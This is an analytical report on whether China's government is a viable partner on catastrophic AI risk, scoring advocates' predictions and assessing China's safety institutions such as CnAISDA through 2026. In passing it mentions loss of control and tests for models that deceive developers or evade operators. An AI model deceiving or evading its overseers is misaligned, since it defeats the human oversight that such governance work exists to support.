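# Is China a viable partner on AI risk? The predictions and the record through 2026

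## What does the claim that China is a viable AI risk partner say, and how can it be tested?

The United States and China build the world's most capable AI systems, and both governments see AI as central to their rivalry. Some scientists and officials fear that these systems could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping terrorists make a biological weapon, or through loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Such harm would cross borders, so analysts in both countries have asked whether the two governments could reduce the danger together. The viable-partner thesis is the claim that China's government is concerned enough about catastrophic AI risk to make and keep useful commitments on it.

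A good deal of American policy depends on whether China is a viable partner on AI risk. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes often hearing the argument that the US must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so the US can't. This conclusion depends on the premise that China won't slow down, and Thompson notes that people who rely on that premise often begin by admitting they aren't experts on China.

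Official contact on AI risk is recent and limited. In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement from a summit in Britain about the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration at first wanted no such talks, but changed its mind in spring 2026 after the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software. Trump and Xi agreed in May to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and in September the two sides held a first AI session inside their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

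### Three strengths of the thesis

People who call China a viable partner can mean very different things. The weakest version of the claim is that Beijing will talk, which it has already done. Julian Gewirtz, formerly senior director for China on the National Security Council, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing first responded coolly to the Biden team's proposal, then agreed when it saw "little downside" in it. McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on the same council, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China's government "has long sought" such a dialogue. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but on either one, Beijing gave up almost nothing by agreeing to meet.

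A more demanding version of the claim holds that Beijing will reduce risk at home, in parallel with the US. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this "AI safety in parallel". Both countries keep building AI, and each tests its models and adds safeguards because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. Talks help by spreading test methods and letting each side judge whether the other has thought seriously about the dangers. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. This approach doesn't require trust, and he thinks binding agreements are "probably not possible right now". MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, propose something similar,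 a regular exchange of technical practice without bargaining.

The strongest version of the claim is that Beijing will accept limits that bind both sides, and will keep to them even when they harm its interests. China would have to give up something it wants on condition that the US does the same, and each side would have to be able to check that the other was complying. McGuire thinks China is "extremely unlikely" to accept meaningful constraints on its ability to catch up, that nobody could verify an agreement, and that China would probably not abide by one. He doesn't reject cooperation as a goal, but he wants the US to tighten its export controls on AI chips until Beijing sees an agreement as in its own interest.

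Evidence that China will talk about AI risk supports the weakest version of the claim, but it does not show that China would keep mutual limits, as the strongest version holds. A government that meant to keep such limits would almost certainly talk about them first, but one with no such intention might talk just as readily. By McGuire's account, the US sent technical experts to the Geneva meeting, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the same mismatch. The fact that the meeting took place is enough to support the weakest version, but the meeting could not have shown what China would be willing to give up.

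Joint statements by leaders are easier to misread as mutual limits. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was not one, because each government already favoured the policy for its own reasons and the negotiators settled only the timing and setting of the announcement. On that account, the two governments were acting in parallel. Something similar may be true of the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Eight days later, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Outsiders cannot tell whether either government is keeping to the terms until the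 two publish them.

### The rival hypothesis

The main rival hypothesis is that China's government uses the language of AI safety to gain status, access to technology or influence over the rules, and would give up little or nothing for safety itself. McGuire emphasizes technology and argues that Beijing treats safety dialogues as a way to get what it needs to catch up. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) raises status as a possible motive for signing the Bletchley declaration. The declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories, and Chinese officials had repeatedly worried about being shut out of international governance, so signing made sense for them whether or not they shared the fears in the text. On influence, PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* reports that China wants the United Nations to lead on AI governance, which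 could sideline the US.

Governments have mixed motives, and Beijing could both fear runaway AI and want American chips. The two hypotheses differ on what China would do if the side benefits disappeared. It would keep making sacrifices for safety if the thesis is right, but would mostly stop if the rival hypothesis is right.

The comparison is harder because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Sheehan warned in 2024 that it can cover anything from extreme risks to censorship. China's early AI regulations required *anquan* evaluations of algorithms, but these were meant to stop content that was politically sensitive or infringed on citizens' rights. Simply counting official documents on AI *anquan* will therefore overstate the case for the thesis.

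### The Chinese bodies in brief

- The Ministry of Foreign Affairs conducts China's diplomacy and answers for it in public; its spokesman confirmed the planned AI dialogue in May 2026.
- The Ministry of Commerce handles trade negotiations with the US, and since the September session took place under that mechanism, AI safety now shares a table with tariffs.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of the internet, data and AI.
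- TC260 is the standards committee under the CAC that writes AI security standards and the AI Safety Governance Framework, an official catalogue of AI risks and remedies.
- The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), founded in February 2025, is the body that China presents abroad as its counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the state-backed bodies that test advanced models in Britain, the US and elsewhere.
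- Shanghai AI Lab is a state-affiliated laboratory that publishes a great deal of safety research, and its head, Zhou Bowen, also leads a working group on AI safety standards.
- Concordia AI is a Beijing-based AI safety organisation that promotes international cooperation and reports in English on Chinese AI safety.
- The main model developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot AI and Zhipu; Chinese companies release most of their models as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters.

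Concordia's evidence calls for some caution because the organisation is both an advocate and a source, and much of the English-language evidence on China comes through it. For example, a column that Jewish World Review carried in September 2026 relied on Concordia for the finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results alongside any release in the past year. Concordia's advocacy is not a reason to discard its figures, and this one is more believable because it is unflattering to the Chinese companies. The more likely problem is selection, since an organisation that hopes for cooperation has more reason to translate speeches that express worry about AI risk than speeches that dismiss it.

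### Costly signals

Costly signals should help separate a sincere partner from an opportunist. These are actions that an insincere party would be unlikely to take because they give up something valuable. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds. A leader can tie hands, by making a public commitment that will bring political punishment if the leader breaks it, or sink costs, by spending at the outset, as a state does when it mobilises troops. In a 2023 brief, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI and added two more kinds. Installment costs fall due in the future, as when a country commits to sustained verification of its AI systems. Reducible costs are incurred up front, but the sender can recover them over time; CSET's examples include investment in AI models that are easier to interpret.

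Most of the evidence that advocates cite is weak by this standard. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that favours international limits on AI, collects thirteen items. Twelve are speeches, documents, interviews or signatures, and the other is the founding of CnAISDA. Xi's repeated calls to keep AI under human control do make it a little harder for him to reverse course, but Fearon's mechanism relies on domestic audiences who punish a leader for backing down, and a ruling party that controls the press probably has less to fear from them.

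The audience for a statement matters too. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned in November 2026 that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. A government that talked about safety only to impress foreigners would have less reason to print this for its own officials. But the warning is still only words, and the article did not call for slowing down.

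Even a signal that requires a large sacrifice can become unreliable over time. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the US might convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them, and describes two difficulties that apply equally to China. A sacrifice that matters to a government today may look trivial once AI has made that government far more powerful. The people in charge can also be replaced or change their minds. These difficulties are much more serious for limits that have to last for decades than for a round of talks.

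### Putting numbers on the evidence

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if its rival is true. Bayes' theorem, in the odds form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) sets out, turns that ratio into a change of belief:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability of the thesis divided by the probability of the rival hypothesis. In this example, someone starts at even odds and treats these two as the only possibilities. The probabilities in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

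| Observation | Probability if the thesis is true | Probability if the rival is true | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the thesis if it happens | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China founds a safety institution without powers | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 56% | 25% |
| China imposes a commercially painful delay on a model for safety reasons | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 86% | 42% |

A concerned government would very probably found an institution, but so would one that wanted a seat at international meetings, so founding one raises belief in the thesis only from 50% to 56%. Failing to take so easy a step would be stronger evidence, lowering belief to 25%. The painful delay raises belief from 50% to 86%, because an opportunist would hardly ever order one. Its absence lowers belief only to 42%, because sincere governments also dislike hurting their own companies and usually won't. That is why the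 table gives the delay a probability of just 0.3 even if the thesis is true.

Adding up signals that require little commitment is mostly a mistake. Five independent events, each with the institution's ratio, would raise belief to 78%. But a speech, a declaration and a new association may all follow from one decision in Beijing to look responsible, in which case they count for little more than one event. Harsh words also require little commitment. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for both slower AI development and tighter chip controls on China. China's foreign ministry called it "fearmongering", and some observers concluded that Beijing had rejected safety cooperation. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, argue that the Party will always answer an attack on itself before it considers the proposal that comes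 with it. If so, the ministry's response was about equally likely under either hypothesis.

People with different starting probabilities can still use the same ratios. A sceptic who gives the thesis a 20% chance of being true would move to 24% on news of the institution and to 60% on news of the delay.

### Verdicts and how much they prove

This report gives each prediction about China one of four verdicts. A prediction is fulfilled if, by early December 2026, the event had happened as the forecaster described it. It is partly fulfilled if only some of the event happened, or if it happened in a weaker form. It is not fulfilled if the event did not happen by the deadline, or within a reasonable time if the forecaster set no deadline. It is not yet testable if the deadline is still ahead or the facts needed to settle it are secret.

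Judging whether a forecaster was right about an event is separate from judging what the event reveals about Beijing. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) calls evidence diagnostic when it changes the relative likelihood of the competing explanations. A fever, for example, shows that a patient is ill but hardly helps a doctor identify the illness. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer works through an invented set of evidence on whether Iraq would retaliate after the US bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. He gives no weight to Saddam Hussein's public statement, because Saddam might say one thing and do the other. He does give weight to more frequent or longer radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents, because they are more likely if Iraq is planning to strike.

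So each verdict also needs a judgement of how well the rival hypothesis would have predicted the same result. If an advocate forecasts a new safety body and China founds one, the forecast is correct but may still be weak evidence for the thesis. Sheehan made a similar point in 2024, before CnAISDA existed, when he said that the mission, leadership and bureaucratic powers the government gave such a body would shed light on the government's priorities. The strength of the evidence also depends on which version of the thesis is being tested. If a Chinese regulator held back a dangerous model on its own initiative, that would be strong evidence for parallel action at home, but much weaker evidence that Beijing would accept a limit because Washington had accepted one too.

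## What did advocates of engagement predict?

Engagement advocates argue that the US or its allies should pursue talks or cooperation with China on AI risk. They rarely publish forecasts. They mostly write policy recommendations for governments and mention in passing how Beijing is likely to behave, so anyone scoring their predictions must first extract them from these papers.

Some of the predictions are explicit statements that something will happen, probably won't, or is feasible. Others are implied by a recommendation that would make little sense unless China behaved in a certain way. For example, Elmgren and Guest (2024), in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, recommended five Chinese institutions as partners for Western AI safety institutes. They did not forecast that any of the five would cooperate, but the recommendation would be of little use if none would.

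Implied predictions should be scored more leniently than explicit ones. A person can sensibly recommend an attempt that will probably fail, if trying has little downside and success would matter a lot. If the attempt fails, that shows an assumption behind the advice was wrong, but not that the person was confident in it.

### Institutions

In August 2024, when China had no national AI safety institute, Sheehan named the creation of one as a signal to watch for. He didn't predict that China would create one, but he predicted that if it did, it was "unlikely to simply copy-paste" the American and British structures, because several parts of the Chinese state were competing to lead on AI governance and would have to agree on a new body.

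Two months later Elmgren and Guest searched open sources for government-linked institutions that already did similar work. They recommended CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, for discussions about testing models, and TC260 for standards. They also recommended Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and an institute at Tsinghua University. They judged Peng Cheng Lab less suitable because of its close links to the Chinese military, even though its director had warned of severe AI accidents.

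The recommendation therefore assumes that enough of the Chinese experts who worry about extreme risks work at institutions that foreign governments can deal with at acceptable risk, and that those institutions have some influence. Elmgren and Guest reported one reason to doubt that influence. An early draft of a TC260 testing standard mentioned long-term risks such as AI deception and biological weapons, but the first draft of the more authoritative national version left them out.

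CnAISDA appeared in February 2025. That June, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, described it as mainly a way to represent China abroad. They predicted that it "could eventually pave the way" for the government to build its own capacity to monitor and reduce catastrophic risks from Chinese models. They called the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July an "early litmus test" of CnAISDA's influence at home, to be judged by how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier AI safety and whether concrete commitments followed. They didn't say which result they expected. They thought the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions, which is close to the rival hypothesis.

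### Red lines

Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, proposed one of the more ambitious plans in *Chinese AI*, a September 2025 episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast. The great powers would agree on "a set of concrete red lines" for advanced AI, ruling out, for example, systems that could spread weapons of mass destruction or copy themselves autonomously. Developers and governments would keep testing models for early warnings, share the most relevant results, and agree in advance on what to do when a model crossed a threshold.

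When the host asked Tse how optimistic he was that the two governments would do any of this, he gave no odds. He pointed to the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, which he said would have seemed surprising a few years earlier, and suggested extending the same principle to other critical systems. His plan implies that Beijing would accept limits on what its own companies build.

The introduction to an earlier Carnegie Council podcast with Tse and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), makes a similar unsupported inference. It notes that China's government and AI community know the risks and are working on them, and concludes that international coordination is "therefore quite possible". That conclusion does not follow from concern alone, since two governments can fear the same danger and each still refuse to slow down first.

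Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, discussed proposals by Chinese and Western scientists, including a framework to halt the development of models that reach certain levels of risk. He suggested that Britain and China "consider" the framework, which implies little about whether he expected them to adopt it.

Other advocates expected much less. Sheehan wrote in 2024 that binding agreements were "a long shot" because the two sides were competing to build powerful systems first and were suspicious of each other. MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in July 2026 that red lines and limits on releasing models "might be part of the dialogue eventually", once a gradual process had restored a minimum of trust. The industry analyst Paul Triolo had suggested that the new talks could define red lines on cyber operations, biosecurity and model theft, but MacCarthy and Schonander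 thought that was more than anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase.

### Responses to proposals for talks

The earliest prediction considered here is in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), by Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard. They urged Biden and Xi to discuss AI privately, perhaps just after a summit in San Francisco that November. Each leader would explain how he saw the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting dangers. After talking to key scientists in both governments, Kissinger and Allison were "confident that this can be a highly productive discussion".

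They were much gloomier about anything beyond discussion. They dismissed proposals for a pause in AI development or a global controlling body because these would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. They argued that no great power had ever given up a technology it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival, and they found it "difficult to be optimistic" that today's leaders could match the success of nuclear arms control.

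A year later Singer called carefully scoped engagement between Britain and China on AI risk "both needed and politically feasible". He argued that the two governments share an interest in preventing terrorists from building a biological weapon with AI, and in keeping models that deceive their developers out of critical infrastructure. Tse (2025), in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, called the lapse of US–China talks after May 2024 a "missed opportunity", which implies that Beijing would have taken part and contributed something useful. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser when the US and China agreed the nuclear statement, made a similar case for engagement in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026).

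MIRI's list of promising signals, first published in April 2026, is the hardest of these works to treat as a prediction. It opens with the claim that China has "consistently signaled a willingness to engage" since at least 2017, but MIRI leaves the reader to infer that China would respond well to an American offer. By October 2026, MIRI had added a speech that Xi gave in July and a TC260 document from September. These may be good evidence about Beijing, but MIRI added them after the fact, so they don't count as predictions.

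The Trump–Xi summit in May 2026 prompted more specific expectations. On the eve of the meeting, Singer (2026) argued in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the timing was much better than in 2024 because China had begun to invest more in safety. He cited Shanghai AI Lab, whose tests for extreme risks had produced results that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called similar to Anthropic's. But Singer thought a grand bargain was neither realistic nor desirable, and he opposed trading American chips for Chinese safety commitments.

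A week after the summit, Concordia AI wrote in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) that the planned dialogue "could pave the way for more substantive breakthroughs". It cited as a precedent the Geneva meeting of May 2024, which the nuclear statement followed six months later. It also recorded a rare deadline. US Treasury Secretary Bessent said that talks could begin within four to eight weeks, or by about mid-July, though China had not confirmed this.

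The Chinese scholars in Concordia's round-up favoured talks but had modest expectations of them. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and preferred narrow exchanges on testing, joint exercises and communication about incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao thought a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic too, and wanted the two sides to agree on red lines. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University predicted that China would not accept rules for risk assessment that the US had written alone.

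Sheehan was as cautious as any of them. Talking to ChinaTalk that same week, he said he had "very low expectations" of a grand bargain in which each country holds back if the other does, or of a hotline that officials would use as soon as something went wrong. He thought the Americans, rather than the Chinese, had put AI safety on the agenda. He wanted to focus on working-level technical conversations about how to test models for dangerous abilities, because Chinese developers' testing for such risks was far below the American level.

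### AI safety in parallel

In July 2026 Sheehan developed this preference into a full proposal, "AI safety in parallel", in which each government makes its own country's models safer whatever the other does. He would use the official dialogue to exchange methods and leave less sensitive matters to Track 2 talks, which are unofficial meetings between scholars or former officials.

The two sides would warn each other of emerging threats and compare ways of testing whether a model can, for example, discover new pathogens or deliberately evade its operator. But a good test for a dangerous ability can also help people build that ability. If even techniques that mainly improve safety seem too risky to share, Sheehan would have the two sides discuss general approaches to testing instead. He expects these discussions to be "delicate but doable".

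He thinks each country could learn from the other. American researchers have more experience with frontier safety research, but Chinese regulators have spent four years running a system of compulsory registration and testing. In his view, that system did not dramatically slow innovation, and the US could learn from how it works without copying the censorship.

Talks are also meant to ease the race by letting each government judge how seriously the other takes the dangers. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's safeguards will assume it has none and feel pressure to hurry. Sheehan admits that talks can't guarantee that Chinese officials will act on what they know, but he thinks talks would help American officials predict whether their counterparts will.

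Even this modest plan depends on forecasts that Beijing will send people who understand testing, let them speak with some candour, and continue without getting chips in return. Sheehan says the US should walk away if Chinese officials only want to trade safety promises for looser export controls. He also concedes that acting in parallel might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

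### Domestic rules

Advocates have made bolder predictions about Chinese regulation than about diplomacy. In September 2025 TC260 published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers nearly thirty risks, including loss of control and help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The framework was voluntary guidance. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) compared it with similar guidance from the American standards agency, NIST, and predicted that China would probably turn its version into binding standards and regulatory tools "much faster".

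Advocates had a track record on which to base their predictions. Four months after the first version of the framework, TC260 had drafted a plan for the standards needed to implement it. By October 2025, some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks.

This is one of the better-made predictions because it includes a mechanism and a country to compare with, but it leaves unclear which risks the binding rules will cover. The precedent concerned content labelling, and Sheehan and Singer themselves expected control of politically sensitive content to stay at the centre of Chinese regulation. The forecast could therefore come true even if China issued no binding rules on biological weapons or loss of control.

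Tse named more specific risks but gave a vaguer timeline. Chinese developers must already test and register consumer-facing models before release, and the rules list 31 categories of risk. He told Cognitive Revolution that regulators could extend this system to cover loss of control or weapons, and that the TC260 framework could help the committee issue specific guidelines "in the coming years". In spring 2026, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) described as a sign of "potential acceleration" in national standards.

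Julian Gewirtz made the most confident forecast about regulation. He told ChinaTalk that Beijing first left its internet companies alone as long as they censored content, and later reined in the whole sector. With AI, he said, "that other shoe has to drop". The table below omits his forecast because a crackdown over finance or lost jobs would prove him right but reveal little about catastrophic risk.

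### Company conduct

Predictions about Chinese companies are scarcer. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments that an industry alliance drew up under the guidance of the industry ministry. Singer saw in this "a surprising consensus" between leading developers in China and the US on the need for safeguards. His description implies that the signatories meant what they signed and would act on it. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes him and responds that the search for common ground should not lead anyone to overlook how China views AI and its strategic importance. Singer, Elmgren and Guest were more careful in their joint paper, which left open whether the commitments would help align Chinese and international standards.

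Tse and Sheehan both argue that Chinese developers have little interest in voluntary tests because they already spend heavily on complying with government rules. If they are right, companies will start to test for catastrophic risks and publish the results mainly when regulators require it, and pledges will make little difference before then.

### The register

| Subject | Date | Source | Claim | Deadline | Type |
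|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Aug 2024 | Sheehan | China "unlikely to simply copy-paste" Western safety institutes | None | Explicit |
| Institutions | Oct 2024 | Elmgren and Guest | Five Chinese bodies "appear to be most promising" as partners | None | Implied |
| Institutions | Jun 2025 | Singer and colleagues | CnAISDA "could eventually pave the way" for state monitoring of catastrophic risks | None | Explicit |
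| Red lines | Aug 2024 | Sheehan | Binding agreements are "a long shot" | None | Explicit |
| Red lines | Sep 2025 | Cognitive Revolution (Tse) | The powers should define "a set of concrete red lines" | None | Implied |
| Red lines | Jul 2026 | MacCarthy and Schonander | Red lines "might be part of the dialogue eventually" | None | Explicit |
| Talks | Oct 2023 | Kissinger and Allison | Leaders' talks can be "a highly productive discussion" | Nov 2023, as a suggestion | Explicit |
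| Talks | Oct 2024 | Singer | UK–China engagement is "both needed and politically feasible" | None | Explicit |
| Talks | Apr 2026 | MIRI | China has "consistently signaled a willingness to engage" | None | Implied |
| Talks | May 2026 | ChinaTalk (Sheehan) | "Very low expectations" of a grand bargain or hotline | None | Explicit |
| Talks | May 2026 | Concordia AI | Dialogue "could pave the way for more substantive breakthroughs" | None | Explicit |
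| Talks | Jul 2026 | Sheehan | Technical exchanges on testing are "delicate but doable" | None | Explicit |
| Domestic rules | Sep 2025 | Cognitive Revolution (Tse) | The framework could lead to specific guidelines | "In the coming years" | Explicit |
| Domestic rules | Oct 2025 | Sheehan and Singer | China will probably turn guidance into binding standards "much faster" than the US | None | Explicit |
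| Company conduct | By Jul 2025 | China Media Project (quoting Singer) | Chinese and US developers share "a surprising consensus" on safeguards | None | Implied |

Only Kissinger and Allison tied their claim to a particular month, and that was just the month when they hoped the leaders would meet. Without a deadline, a prediction that hasn't come true can't be shown to be wrong, because it still might. None of the fifteen predictions includes a probability either, so readers can't tell a hunch from a firm expectation. The phrase "could pave the way", which appears twice, is compatible with a 5 percent chance of success or a 90 percent chance.

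The problem with the pessimistic entries is instead that they were fairly safe predictions, because rival powers seldom sign binding agreements on a new technology within a couple of years. Sheehan deserves credit for forecasting correctly, but a correct forecast of this kind doesn't support the viable-partner thesis. If anything, it counts slightly against the version in which China accepts mutual limits.

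The fifteen predictions in the table are also less independent than they appear. Sheehan or Singer made eight of them, alone or with co-authors, and three more come from Tse or Concordia AI. These few people read the same documents and attend the same meetings, so one mistaken assumption they share could make most of the predictions wrong.

### Two vague claims made testable

A testable version of a claim needs a deadline and an event that two people who disagree about China would both recognise. The prediction that CnAISDA could pave the way for state monitoring might become:

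> By 1 December 2026, a Chinese government body will have the legal power to require tests of frontier models for help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, or loss of control, and will have published results for at least three Chinese models.

A regulator has legal power, unlike an association that attends conferences, and published results show that the power is being used. The number three is arbitrary, but it means that a single showcase test is not enough. The rewrite omits the original's suggestion that CnAISDA would help bring the change about. Testing that would require further evidence, such as a regulator adopting test methods that CnAISDA's members had developed.

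Concordia AI's hope for more substantive breakthroughs could read:

> By 1 December 2026, the US and Chinese governments will have published the same text, which commits each to a specific new action on AI risk and names the office responsible.

Requiring the same text from both sides excludes an account that only one has given. The word "new" excludes policies that both governments already followed, which raises a disagreement about the 2024 nuclear statement. Concordia treats the statement as the product of the previous dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander think it only endorsed existing policy, so it would fail this test. Anyone who wants to count it as a breakthrough has to loosen the wording and accept that such agreements may change very little.

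Both rewrites still lack odds, which only the original forecasters could have supplied. They were also written in December 2026, when the writer already knew most of what had happened and could choose wording that made the predictions look right or wrong. An advocate who had written the same sentences in 2025 or May 2026 would have risked being wrong.

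## Has China built AI safety institutions with real capacity?

China founded CnAISDA, its counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes, in February 2025, six months after Sheehan had named creating such a body as a signal to watch. CnAISDA's capacity is less clear. It is a network of organisations that already existed, and any ability China has to test models for dangerous capabilities belongs to those organisations.

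### How CnAISDA arose

Britain and the US announced their AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. According to Singer and colleagues, this encouraged a small group of well-connected Chinese experts to seek a Chinese institute. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea. A month later the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for the next five years, adopted the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The Party did not specify which risks it meant, but its official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations.

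Several groups then competed for the role. New institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute. Rather than choose one, the government combined the main contenders in a network, CnAISDA, which made its public debut at the Paris AI summit. The foreign institutes had already formed an international network without China, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interpreted the new body as China's attempt to join the international discussion.

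CnAISDA has eight founding members, according to Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). They are Tsinghua and Peking universities, Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and two organisations under the industry ministry, CAICT and CCID. CCID stands out because it has done little work on AI and mostly supports industry associations. Singer and colleagues therefore suspect that it handles administration or represents economic development interests.

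Some of the people involved have warned of catastrophe for years. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humans would "be eliminated" if they did nothing about AI. Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, co-wrote a *Science* article warning of an irreversible loss of control. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, has been the main public spokesperson. Their concern appears sincere, but it is weaker evidence of what the government fears.

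No published law defines CnAISDA's mandate. At its launch, it called for scientific consensus on risks and red lines. In the English text, it also proposed "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks, but in the Chinese text it called for early warning of such systems without mentioning thresholds. Its name also puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

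So far CnAISDA has mostly produced meetings and statements. In July 2025 it hosted the World AI Conference's first plenary on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. It also reissued the Chinese companies' safety commitments with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, though AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted that DeepSeek was missing from the second round. The conference had mixed results on the test that Singer and colleagues had set for it. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference, and the organisers released a governance plan with detailed safety proposals, but it was unclear how anyone would implement them.

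A year later CnAISDA held a closed-door workshop on testing and standards for more than 70 people, including British and American delegates. Yao presented Tsinghua's work on automated testing and listed loss of control over long tasks as one of the three main categories of risk. CnAISDA itself does not test models, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap*.

### Comparison with the British and American institutes

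Britain's institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| | CnAISDA | UK institute | US institute (CAISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | None known; its exact tie to the government is unclear | Government body, not a regulator | Government body, not a regulator |
| Budget | None of its own as of October 2025 | £50 million a year at founding | Asia Society gives no figure |
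| Technical staff | None of its own as of October 2025 | Over 100 full-time staff, technical share not given | Asia Society gives no figure |
| Access to unreleased models | No agreements known | Voluntary | Voluntary agreements with five developers |
| Published evaluations | None of its own; some members publish | Yes | Yes, but officials reportedly ordered a pause in June 2026 |

CnAISDA's July 2026 description of itself mentions no budget or employees. No figure is available for its eight members' combined spending on safety testing, so the comparison may understate Chinese capacity. Canada, France and India also built their institutes as networks, so a network structure alone doesn't show that Beijing lacks interest.

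China is least behind on legal authority. Neither Western institute can stop a company from releasing a model, and China already has a regulator with more power than either, the CAC, which runs compulsory testing and registration of public AI services. But in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues write that the Chinese officials and researchers they met at the Shanghai conference described a regulatory system concerned mainly with information control, and much less with weapons or loss of control.

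Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in both countries. CAISI understands frontier models but can only make recommendations, while American security agencies have authority but are less suited to testing models. China's gap may be easier to close because the CAC could require developers to submit to tests that Shanghai AI Lab or CAICT already know how to run.

The biggest difference from the US is in outside testers' access to models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI let CAISI evaluate advanced models. An executive order from June 2026 also encourages developers to give the US government up to 30 days' access before release. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since 2024. Asia Society found no comparable integration of outside testers into Chinese companies. Early access arguably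 matters more in China, because a developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

Shanghai AI Lab is the closest thing China has to a national evaluator of AI models. It trains large models and runs OpenCompass, a platform that covers hundreds of benchmarks. But Triolo sees little public evidence that the lab can demand unreleased models from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect a regulator's decision. It also has a conflict of interest, since it would be evaluating its competitors' models.

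CAICT has the broadest official testing programme. In February 2026 it extended its safety benchmark to cover deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, but Concordia AI found that the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new categories. In 2025 CAICT published results only on hallucinations and the security of coding models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how CAICT invites companies to register for its assessments. CAICT has usually published the results without naming the companies, so readers can learn that some Chinese models fail but not which ones.

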